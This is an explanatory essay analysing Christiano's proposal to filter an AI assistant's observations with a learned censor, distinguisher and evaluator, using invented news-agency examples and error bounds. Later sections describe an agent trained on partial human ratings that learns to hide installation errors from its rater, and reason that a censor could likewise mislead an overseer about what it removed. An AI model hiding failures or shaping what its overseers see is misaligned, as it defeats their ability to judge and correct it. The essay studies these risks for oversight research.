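### Hiding as little as possible

In the basic version, the censor processes each test observation before the distinguisher does, and may replace any of its bits with an asterisk. Let *o*∖*H* be the observation *o* with the bits in the set *H* hidden. The censor chooses *H* to

minimise |*H*| subject to *D*(*o*∖*H*) ≤ 0.99

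where |*H*| is the number of hidden bits and *D* is the distinguisher's probability that what remains is test data. In other words, the distinguisher must give at least a 1% probability that the filtered observation is training data. The same limit stopped the system earlier, but now an observation that exceeds it loses some of its bits and goes ahead.

The synthesizer also produces filtered observations, and its reward is the same as before. For the pope's message, it could alter a previous day's text, write the new date and replace the signature with asterisks. The overseer labels such messages in the morning. When the real message arrives later in the day, the censor hides its signature, so the actor receives a message in the same form as those she labelled.

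The censor would have to hide so many bits of the signature that no computer could try every possibility, though those bits would still be a small part of a message with photographs attached. Hiding only ten bits wouldn't be enough, because a program could check all 1,024 ways of filling the gap.

### A message with four clues

Suppose a news agency has an act-based assistant that decides whether to publish the pope's message, hold it or ask the editor, who is the overseer. Besides the text, each observation contains four clues to its age: the signature, a news photograph of the morning's crowd, the height of the sun in a webcam picture, and the date. The developers weight training and test data equally, so the odds that a message is new start at 1 to 1. Each clue multiplies them by

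*p*_test(clue) / *p*_train(clue)

if the clues are independent. In this invented case, the signature multiplies the odds by 10⁹, the photograph by 500 and the sun by 20. The date multiplies them by 1, because the synthesizer writes the right date as often as it appears in real messages.

| What the censor hides | Odds that the message is new | Chance that it is training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
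| Nothing | 10 trillion to 1 | Almost zero | Fails |
| Signature | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | Fails |
| Signature and sun | 500 to 1 | 0.2% | Fails |
| Signature and photograph | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | Passes |
| Signature, photograph and sun | 1 to 1 | 50% | Passes, but hides more than necessary |

A 1% chance corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The signature and the photograph each exceed those odds on their own, so the censor has to hide both, but it can then leave the sun visible.

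These factors depend on the synthesizer as well as the news. If the synthesizer became good enough at generating crowd photographs to cut their factor from 500 to 4, the photograph and the sun together would give odds of 80 to 1, and the censor would need to hide only the signature.

The asterisks are also evidence of whether an observation is real. Suppose the censor hides the signature and photograph in one real observation out of ten, but the synthesizer hides both in only one artificial observation out of 1,000. Hiding them then multiplies the odds that the message is real by 100, to 2,000 to 1, and the message fails. The synthesizer therefore has to predict what the censor will hide as well as the day's events.

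Real clues are rarely independent. If the news photograph shows the same sky as the webcam, hiding the sun in one picture leaves it visible in the other. An observation can also be new only in how its parts combine, as when two people who both appear in old messages meet for the first time. With four clues, the censor could check all 16 combinations, of which four pass. A message of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check, so the censor has to learn what to hide.

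### The right action on an unfamiliar observation

Let *h*(*s*) be the action that the overseer would recommend for a filtered observation *s*. With the censor in place, the intended action on a new observation *o* is

*h*(*o*∖*H*)

where *H* is the set of bits the censor hides. The assistant should do what the human would recommend on the filtered version.

Without filtering, the definition relied on imagining that the observation had appeared in the training data, however improbable that was. A filtered observation has at least a 1% chance of being training data, so the question is about something that could easily have been on the editor's desk that morning. The supplier's message with the conflicting date becomes easier to handle for the same reason. Either the censor hides the sky, or the synthesizer has produced enough similar skies that the overseer has answered questions about some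 of them. Christiano claimed that if the scheme works, it "cleanly defines the intended behavior of the actor even on unprecedented data".

"Cleanly" is a slight overstatement, because the definition depends on the threshold, and Christiano doesn't argue for 1% over other values. The next table shows what would happen to the pope's message under other thresholds, assuming the sun takes up fewer bits than the photograph.

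| Minimum chance of being training data | Highest odds allowed | What the censor hides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | Signature, photograph and sun |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | Signature and photograph |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | Signature and sun |

The editor might publish a message that came with a picture of the crowd and hold one that came with only a picture of the sky. If so, the developers' choice of threshold changes which action counts as right. A better synthesizer can also change this, because it changes what the censor has to hide. The definition also doesn't take into account whether the hidden facts would have changed her mind.

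### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold limits how often the actor can go wrong, though Christiano's post doesn't derive the limit. The derivation assumes an ideal distinguisher, whose output is exactly the share of test data among observations like the one in front of it. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the contest between image generator and classifier, interprets the classifier's training as maximising the log-likelihood of the correct labels. For filtered observations 20 times as common in test data as in training data, that means maximising

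20 log *D* + log(1 − *D*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *D* = 20/21, or 95.2%. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) solves the general case the same way. The first table shows the remaining 4.8%.

As before, *D*(*s*) ≤ 0.99 then means that *p*_test(*s*) ≤ 99 *p*_train(*s*). Let ℓ(*s*) be the size of the actor's error on *s*, measured against the overseer's recommendation *h*(*s*). Errors can't be negative, so

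E_test[ℓ] = Σ *p*_test(*s*) ℓ(*s*) ≤ 99 Σ *p*_train(*s*) ℓ(*s*) = 99 E_train[ℓ]

The average test error is at most 99 times the average training error. This limit covers every observation, because the censor keeps hiding bits until the observation passes. When the system could only stop or go ahead, a limit of this size covered only the observations that passed.

The result is a special case of one by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*. They proved a family of limits on a learner's error when its inputs come from a different distribution than in training. At one extreme, the limit uses the largest ratio between the two distributions, which here is 99. Another member of the family uses the average ratio over the test data, *d*₂, and the largest possible error, *M*:

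E_test[ℓ] ≤ √(*d*₂ × *M* × E_train[ℓ])

Suppose the average ratio is 2 and the largest possible error is 1. If the training error is 1%, this formula limits the test error to 14%, while the 99-fold limit allows 99%. If the training error is one in a million, the 99-fold limit is tighter, at about 0.01% compared with 0.14%.

Mansour and colleagues' basic results assume that each input has the same correct answer in both distributions. Measuring errors against *h*(*s*) meets this assumption, provided the editor would give the same answer to a filtered message whether it was artificial or real. The assumption would fail if errors were measured against what she would recommend for the complete message, because two messages that look identical after filtering may call for different actions.

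Mansour and colleagues also proved that their limits are nearly tight. The worst case arises when the learner's errors fall on the inputs most over-represented in the new distribution. The censor makes something like this more likely because it hides as little as it can. Unfamiliar observations therefore tend to end up close to 99 to 1, and the actor is most likely to get those wrong.

The guarantee also requires many labels. If the editor labels 2,000 filtered messages and finds no serious errors, she can rule out training error rates above about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Multiplying by 99 gives a test error rate of up to 15%. To bring that down to 1%, she would need about 30,000 labels without a serious error. With random labelling of real decisions, the factor is 1, so the same 2,000 labels would rule out anything above about 0.15%, but she could not stop work after the morning.

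As with random labelling, a low average error doesn't rule out a disaster on a rare decision. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research that Christiano mentored at OpenAI, singles out this kind of failure as especially worrying.

No real distinguisher is ideal. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that the ideal classifier expresses a ratio of two probability densities, although neither is explicitly available to the model. A real distinguisher has to learn this ratio from examples, which is hard near the threshold. If 1% of the observations of some kind are training data, a sample of 100 of them has a 37% chance of including none, and the distinguisher could easily learn to treat that kind as never occurring in training. The censor would then hide too much. If the distinguisher instead overestimates the chance that an observation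 is training data, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Programs instead of asterisks

Counting bits is a poor way to measure what an observation loses. Given a choice between hiding a payee's 200-bit account number and a 50,000-bit company logo, the basic censor would hide the account number. Removing individual bits also can't soften a clue or replace it with a summary.

Christiano therefore proposed general filtering. The censor may specify any program *P*, including one that uses random numbers. The system runs the program on the observation and passes on both the program and its output:

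(*P*, *P*(*o*))

The program could extract high-level features, replace a large part of the data with a summary, or hide something that doesn't correspond to particular bits.

For example, a program could check the pope's signature, delete it and report only that it was valid. The synthesizer can easily write "valid", so the clue's factor falls from 10⁹ to about 1. The actor still learns that the message is genuine, which it couldn't when the signature was replaced with asterisks.

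Disclosing the program matters because the word "valid" could otherwise come from a program that always prints it. The censor could also copy the crowd photograph into the program's text, since it chooses *P* after processing the observation. Because the distinguisher receives the program too, a photograph hidden there would count towards the odds like any other clue.

The censor can add randomness to blur a clue instead of removing it. The sun's height at noon changes only slightly from one late-November day to the next. If the program reported that height with a random error with a standard deviation of one degree, the report would almost never double the odds that the picture was a day newer. The actor could still tell noon from late afternoon.

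Privacy researchers have trained similar systems. *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes* (2020) describes a method that removes sensitive information and then replaces it with an independent random sample. An increasingly strong adversary provides the training signal, much as the distinguisher does for the censor. Adding the random replacement gave stronger privacy than only obscuring the information, and better utility at any given level of privacy. In Christiano's scheme, the sensitive information would be anything that shows how recent an observation is.

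Christiano called general filtering "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques". He wrote this no later than February 2016, when he last edited the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which lists the post. Language models can now write a summary or a short program on request, so a censor that produces programs is easier to imagine, but training it to choose the right program is a separate problem.

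### Deciding which filter is best

Once the censor can use any program, "hide as few bits as possible" no longer defines its task. It should leave the observation as useful as possible, but somebody has to judge how useful it is. The overseer can't do this by comparing the filtered message with the real one, because the real one doesn't exist yet when she does her labelling.

Christiano's solution is a fifth learner, the evaluator. In the morning, the overseer looks at the synthesizer's filtered observations and scores each from 0 to 1 by how much of the important information it seems to keep. The evaluator learns to predict her scores. Later in the day, the censor looks for a program whose output has a high predicted score and at least a 1% chance of being training data.

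He doubted that people could give such scores consistently, since the editor has no standard for what kind of filtered message deserves 0.73. She may also be unable to tell whether the missing part was critical. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, he describes the same difficulty with rating actions. His opinion of an option depended on the alternatives, and he often had no absolute sense of how good it was. Scores have to reflect slight differences to reward small improvements, but that makes them harder to keep consistent. If two filtered messages deserve 0.71 and 0.74, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the better message will get the higher score only about two times in three.

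He therefore preferred to show the overseer two filtered versions of the same message and ask which is more useful. This changes the work of four learners:

- The synthesizer produces pairs of observations that are supposed to be two filtered versions of one original.
- The distinguisher estimates whether a pair came from the synthesizer or from a real test observation.
- The evaluator predicts which version the overseer would prefer.
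- The censor learns to produce versions that compare well with others it might have produced.

The 99-fold limit still holds after the change. If every pair is at most 99 times as likely in test as in training, then adding up the pairs that contain a particular version shows that the version itself is also at most 99 times as likely.

Preferences between pairs can be circular. The editor might prefer a version with a caption to one with the sun's height, the sun's height to a list of names, and the list of names to the caption, so that no version is best. *Optimizing with comparisons* treats such a choice as a game in which two players each pick an option and the preferred option wins. One learner can play both sides, and if training converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium, which here means picking each version a third of the time. Christiano was content with this because no alternative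 reliably beats an option in the equilibrium.

Pairs also create a problem that his post doesn't discuss. Suppose one version shows the sun, with a factor of 20, and the other shows a blurred crowd photograph, with a factor of 30. Each passes alone, but together they give odds of 600 to 1, so a distinguisher that judges the whole pair would reject it. The censor could never offer that comparison, although it might be the one the editor most needs to make.

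### One message, five learners

With general filtering, a day at the news agency might go like this:

1. In the morning, the synthesizer takes an old papal message, changes the text and writes today's date. It adds the result of a signature check ("valid"), an invented caption for the crowd photograph and a plausible height for the sun. It also produces a second version without the caption and the sun.
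2. The editor recommends an action for each version. She would publish the one with the caption, and would want the assistant to ask her about the other. She marks the version with the caption as more useful.
3. The actor trains on her recommendations and the evaluator on her preferences. The distinguisher trains on artificial pairs and on pairs from earlier days' real messages.
4. The real message arrives at noon. The censor considers several programs, using the distinguisher to exclude outputs that are too unfamiliar and the evaluator to compare the rest.
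5. The actor receives the chosen version, predicts that the editor would say "publish", and the assistant publishes the message.

The next table gives invented figures for step 4. The caption's factor is 3, because the synthesizer is fairly good at captions.

| What the actor would receive, besides the text and date | Odds that the message is new | Chance that it is training data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
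| Signature, photograph and sun | 10 trillion to 1 | Almost zero | Excluded |
| "Valid", photograph and sun | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | Excluded |
| "Valid", caption and sun | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | Passes, and the evaluator prefers it |
| "Valid" only | 1 to 1 | 50% | Passes, but less useful |

The editor could leave after step 3. The synthesizer only had to produce messages similar enough to the filtered one. It didn't predict what the pope would say, and nobody had to forge his signature.

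The assistant's memory makes this harder, because it is part of the observation and grows more detailed the longer the system works. After a year, the assistant might have notes on thousands of messages, including one from an hour ago. The synthesizer would have to produce a believable memory for each artificial message, and the censor would have to filter the real memory. Developers would also have to train the agent on isolated moments, each with its stored state, instead of letting it learn from continuous interaction. Christiano acknowledged that this gives up techniques that were then essential, and he didn't know whether it was practical. But he thought compatibility with the scheme would be a good test of whether a way of representing the world suits act-based agents.

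### "Not very good"

Christiano called general filtering only a "slightly less terrible" version of basic filtering, and wrote that the synthesizer and the censor would still have extraordinarily complex roles. He judged the whole scheme "not very good", but he took it as a sign that the obstacle is practical rather than theoretical and was optimistic that someone would find a better solution.

The argument is sound as far as the definition goes. If every other filter fails, the censor can hide the entire observation, and a blank message will pass as long as the synthesizer sometimes produces one. The editor can say what she would want the agent to do about a blank message, presumably ask her. So every observation, however strange, has an intended action and is subject to the 99-fold limit.

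But an assistant that often received blank messages would be little better than one that stopped whenever it met something new. Christiano's key question was whether the synthesizer can anticipate the next day's data well enough, or whether the censor will have to remove information the assistant needs. He thought the synthesizer's task was "at least possibly possible", because the synthesizer can reuse old data and the censor can use any program.

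## What filtering loses

The censor sometimes hides the detail that should decide what the assistant does. Suppose the pope's press office attaches a notice to today's message, warning that the text falsely accuses a living person and asking news agencies to hold it until a corrected version arrives. Earlier notices dealt only with copyright, so the distinguisher easily recognises this one as new, and the censor replaces it with asterisks. That morning, the editor recommended publishing several artificial messages that had asterisks in place of the notice. The assistant follows her recommendation and publishes the accusation.

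This is the right action under Christiano's definition, and it doesn't count as an error under the 99-fold limit, even though the editor would have held the message if she had read the notice.

### Publishing, asking or waiting

Let *q* be the share of hidden notices that would have changed the editor's answer, *L* the cost of publishing a message she would have held, and *c* the cost of asking her. Publishing on the filtered version costs *qL* on average, so asking is cheaper when

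*q* > *c*/*L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongly published message costs the agency $20,000 and a question to the editor costs $50. If the editor has gone home, the assistant has to wait until morning, which costs $1,000 in lost readers.

| Share of hidden notices that would change her answer | Publish on the filtered version | Ask the editor | Wait until morning |
|---|---|---|---|
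| 0.1% | $20 | $50 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $50 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $50 | $1,000 |

Asking becomes the better choice at 0.25%, and waiting at 5%. The comparison with waiting matters more here, because Christiano designed the scheme for times when the overseer is unavailable. An assistant that stopped at every unfamiliar notice would often lose more than one that sometimes published a bad message.

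The editor can build this reasoning into her labels. If she thinks that 10% of hidden notices matter, she can recommend waiting whenever the notice is missing, and the assistant will wait. The definition then gives the best action for someone who can't read the notice. But she has to know *q* for a day that hasn't happened yet, and the artificial messages she labels have no real notice under the asterisks. Past days are a poor guide, because press offices send warnings when something unusual has happened, and the censor hides what is unusual. The share of hidden notices that matter is therefore likely to rise on the days when the editor's estimate is most out of date.

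### Judging usefulness without the original

The editor whose judgements train the evaluator may not know whether the missing part of a message was critical. Comparing two versions helps if one includes what the other leaves out. If one version shows that a notice is about copyright, she knows that the other lost nothing by omitting it. But any version that quotes today's warning is too unfamiliar to pass the distinguisher, so both versions omit it and she can only compare what remains.

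A program might get around this by reporting only whether the notice asks agencies to hold the message. The report passes if the synthesizer writes "hold requested" at least one ninety-ninth as often as it appears in real messages. The evaluator will favour such a program only if the morning's artificial messages included hold requests and the editor marked those versions as more useful. This requires a person to anticipate the danger, or the synthesizer to generate examples of it, beforehand.

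Christiano's post on Arbital mentions that such feedback becomes possible the next morning, so the editor can also check the censor's work then. By that time the complete message is old data, and she can say whether the hidden notice would have changed her mind. Her answers could train a better evaluator, but only after the first mistake of each kind.

### What the asterisks reveal

The choice of what to hide can carry information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) describe a user who asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Her assistant knows which versions will work with her other software but can tell her only by removing versions from the list, so it removes the ones that won't work. A user who knows the assistant does this learns more from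 the shortened list than from the full one.

The same reasoning applies to the asterisks over the pope's notice. Suppose 1% of notices are warnings, and the censor hides 90% of the warnings and 2% of the routine notices. It then hides the notice in 2.88% of messages, and

0.9% / (0.9% + 1.98%) = 31%

of those hidden notices are warnings. Publishing a message with a hidden notice costs $6,250 on average, so the assistant should ask, or wait if the editor has gone home. Asking about every such message would cost the agency only $1.44 per message overall.

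To recommend this, the editor needs to know what the censor tends to hide. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows an assistant's fixed policy can form well-calibrated beliefs from what it lets her see, even when it hides things, though she will be less certain than if it hid nothing. If the policy changes from round to round, she only needs to know the first policy and the rule for updating it. Christiano's censor keeps learning, so in practice the developers would have to give the editor recent figures on what it hid and how often that mattered.

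Filtering can even improve decisions when the decision-maker is imperfect. In another example from the same paper, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues model the user as making more mistakes when the options seem close in value. For one value of the model's parameter, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she picks the wrong setting more often when the manual shows that little is at stake. The gain is small and depends on the model of human error, but it shows that the amount of information removed is a poor measure of the harm done.

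### Details that the distinguisher misses

A distinguisher less perceptive than the actor lets revealing details through. The censor makes this worse by searching many filters for one that passes the distinguisher and that the evaluator rates highly. This search tends to pick filters whose output the distinguisher wrongly judges familiar, just as an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating tends to pick one whose rating is an overestimate.

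Suppose the distinguisher puts the odds that a filtered message is new at 60 to 1, but the caption names an official nobody had heard of before today. The name multiplies the true odds by 200, to 12,000 to 1, but the distinguisher fails to detect it. If the actor makes serious errors on one in a million training messages, the limit on its error rate for messages like this is 1.2%, instead of the 0.006% that the distinguisher's estimate implies. If the actor detects that the name is new, it must also guess again what the editor would have said in an improbable situation.

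### People who rate what they only partly see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related problem in systems that learn from human ratings. The agent sees everything relevant, but the person judging it sees only part, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever run seems better given that belief. A standard training method treats her preferences as though she had seen everything.

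Let *J*(π) be the true average score of a policy π, and *J*_obs(π) the average score that the person believes it earned. Let *E*⁺(π) be the average amount by which she overestimates the agent's runs, and *E*⁻(π) the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

*J*_obs(π) = *J*(π) + *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π)

Training maximises *J*_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each compared with the policy that is truly best:

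- Deceptive inflation means that the agent increases *E*⁺ and thereby looks better, with a higher *J*_obs.
- Overjustification means that the agent reduces *E*⁻, so the person underestimates it less, but achieves a lower true score *J*.

They prove that the trained agent shows at least one of these faults if training picks a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the person. The trained policy then has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the best one, so by the equation, either its *E*⁺ must be higher or its *E*⁻ must be lower. The result assumes that each situation always produces the same observation, that the person's choices follow a standard statistical model, and that the training method has unlimited comparisons.

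In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, with error messages left on or turned off. The outcome is worth 1 with only the drivers, 11 if CUDA also works, −4 if the CUDA installation fails, and −5 if it fails and the agent has hidden the failure. If the log mentions only the drivers, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. In one setting, the CUDA installation works half the time and she gives each explanation a 50% chance, so she values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

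| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average score | Average score she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with error messages off | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the behaviour in the second row, which is deceptive inflation. In this example, the agent hides errors whenever the human puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6. In experiments with a simulated human, the agent's behaviour changed at the threshold the formula predicted.

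More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which scores 1. If the person is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure, she rates stopping at −4.4. The agent instead attempts the installation with the messages left on, which scores −2.5 on average. This is overjustification, because the agent accepts a worse result to avoid appearing to hide something.

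### Who controls what stays hidden

The agent in the CUDA example can choose to turn off the error messages, and training rewards it for doing so. In Christiano's scheme, another learner decides what to hide. The actor is trained to predict the editor's recommendation and receives the same filtered message that she would judge, so it has no extra knowledge to exploit and gains nothing from a hidden notice.

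The censor, however, is in a similar position to that agent. It sees the whole message, chooses what stays visible, and is scored on a person's judgements of partial messages. Deceptive inflation would mean making those versions look more complete than they are, for example by deleting a sentence that refers to the missing notice. Overjustification would mean filling the space below the 99-to-1 limit with reassuring accounts of what the censor removed, instead of details the actor needs. Passing on the filtering program makes deceptive inflation harder to hide if the editor can read the program. Nobody has built such a censor, so this is an inference from the theory.

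The actor could also gain some control over what the censor hides through its stored notes, which the censor filters too. An actor rewarded for ratings over many steps might learn to write notes in a form that the censor tends to hide. An act-based actor has no such incentive, because it gets no credit for later ratings.

Emmons and colleagues find that an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants may still change what she sees in order to learn her preferences. In one case, a user is about to choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as though it specialises in graphics chips, because her choice will then reveal which kind she prefers. The incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can communicate freely. This is a reason both to let the assistant ask questions and to keep it from controlling the filter.

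Developers could also correct for what the person believed when she gave her rating. When Lang and colleagues gave the training method an exact model of those beliefs, the method found the best policy in three out of four settings where standard training had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors, because the person's choices were compatible with more than one set of values. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea for people who think in terms of a few features, not whole sequences of events. They discuss a simulated robot hand that people praised for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the praise as approval of grasping. Their work is theoretical,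 and they suggest that language models might provide the belief models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train a monitor that reads the agent's full record.

For the news agency, the corresponding correction would be to ask the editor what she thinks the asterisks cover. If she says "copyright terms", the developers know that her recommendation to publish doesn't apply to a warning.

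### A robot that acts on a familiar state

A robotics experiment comes close to testing the censor's basic idea. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) introduced IODA, a method for people who take over part of a robot's movement. A detector trained on the robot's normal runs checks whether the current state is unfamiliar. If it is, IODA gives the robot's policy the closest state from those runs instead of the real one. In a simulated navigation task with 1,000 recorded runs, IODA let a simulated user steer the robot to points outside its usual area and then on to its goal. Without IODA, the robot reached both outside points only half the time in one version of the task.

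In *Imagining In-distribution States* (2024), Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues then tried it with 18 people and a real robot arm. The arm had learned to carry a cup of liquid without spilling it. Participants watched it do this three times, then controlled the rotation of its wrist while it carried a cup of beads along a flower bed. They had a minute to pour the beads evenly into five containers. Tilting the cup put the arm in a state that never occurred in its normal runs.

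Each participant tried three versions of the robot, in varying order. The unaltered policy often moved the cup in unexpected directions once it tilted. A second version stopped moving along its path while beads were spilling. Under IODA, the policy received a familiar state from a normal run, so the arm continued roughly along its usual path.

IODA gave much better pouring results than the unaltered policy, but only slightly better results than stopping. The Bayes factor for the second comparison was about 3, meaning the results were about three times as likely if the two methods differed as if they didn't. Participants also finished faster with IODA and said it came closest to what they expected. Many worked out how to use the stopping robot after some trial and error. The same people tried all three versions, but the statistical tests assumed a separate group for each, so the exact strength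 of the evidence is uncertain.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that acting on a familiar version of a situation can be better than stopping. The case was favourable, though, because the hidden fact was the cup's tilt, which the participant wanted the robot to ignore. If the wrist had slipped by accident, IODA would have kept pouring beads over the flowers, while the robot that stops would have limited the spill. A person also controlled the wrist throughout, whereas the news agency's editor may have left for the day.

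IODA also differs from the censor by giving the policy a false state, chosen by numerical distance, with no sign that anything has changed. The censor leaves a visible gap or passes on its program, so the editor can recommend caution when something is missing. IODA has no labels for the states it substitutes and no evaluator to judge what the substitution lost.

### Removing knowledge inside the network

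Another proposal, from a MIRI workshop, would remove information from the AI's internal representations instead of its observations. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* aims to prevent an AI with a narrow task from solving it by unwanted means, such as manipulating people. Additional networks try to extract forbidden information from the main network's representations, and training changes the main network so that these attempts fail. To preserve performance, the method removes only knowledge beyond what some known-safe model already has. For example, an AI might learn to play text adventure games well without understanding human psychology better than an ordinary language model does.

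The internal method is meant to keep an AI from knowing dangerous things, while Christiano's censor is meant to keep the actor within the range of situations the overseer has judged. The editor can read a filtered message and say what she would do with it, but she can't read a network's internal representations.

Commenters on the proposal objected that the extracting networks need a precise definition of what is forbidden. Without one, the AI would settle on the best solution that those networks failed to detect. One commenter also expected the method to make forbidden knowledge less attractive to a very capable system without ruling it out. Christiano's censor needs no such definition, because the distinguisher learns from examples what counts as new, but both methods remove only what the opposing network can detect.

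### Why matching data is not enough

Even a perfect distinguisher would leave a more basic problem. The synthesizer and censor try to make training and test data look alike, and researchers in domain adaptation, the study of learners that have to work on a different kind of data from their training data, have examined when this helps. A well-known result by Ben-David and colleagues limits a rule's error on the new data. In the form given in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), it is

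err_test(*f*) ≤ err_train(*f*) + ½*d* + β

Here, *f* is the rule the learner has found, and *d* measures how easily rules of the allowed kind can reveal a difference between the two data sets. The last term, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines it, is the smallest combined error that any single rule could achieve:

β = min [err_train(*f*) + err_test(*f*)]

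Filtering can reduce *d* to zero, but it can also raise β. Suppose every message looks the same after filtering, both in training and in real use, so *d* is zero. In training, the right answer is always "publish", but 30% of the real messages have a warning hidden under the asterisks and call for "hold". Any rule must give every message the same answer. "Publish" is never wrong in training and is wrong for 30% of the real messages, while "hold" is always wrong in training and wrong for 70% of the real ones. The best combined error is therefore 30%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that removing the difference between the data sets may not be enough.

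*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a recent approach in which the learner may reject new data instead of guaranteeing a low error on it. This resembles the earlier stage of Christiano's scheme, in which the system stopped when an observation was too unfamiliar. But a filter can undermine such a check by hiding the part of a message that contains a warning. The message then looks familiar, so the system has no reason to reject it.

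Measuring errors against the editor's answer to the filtered message avoids this conflict, but her answer to the complete message can still differ. If *a* is the actor's choice, *o* the complete observation and *h* her recommendation, then

P(*a* ≠ *h*(*o*)) ≤ P(*a* ≠ *h*(*o*∖*H*)) + P(*h*(*o*∖*H*) ≠ *h*(*o*))

The first term on the right is the chance that the actor mispredicts her answer to the filtered message, and the 99-fold limit applies to this term. The second is the chance that the hidden details would have changed her answer, and nothing in the scheme limits it.

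Developers could at least measure the second term after the fact. Each morning, the editor could take a random sample of the previous day's filtered messages, recommend an action for each, and only then see the complete version. If she changed no answers in 60 cases, she could be 95% confident that the hidden details mattered less than about 5% of the time. With the costs above, that would be enough to prefer publishing to waiting overnight. To prefer publishing to asking a $50 question, she would need about 1,200 cases without a change. Both estimates describe the previous day's news, so they would not have warned her about the first notice of a new kind.
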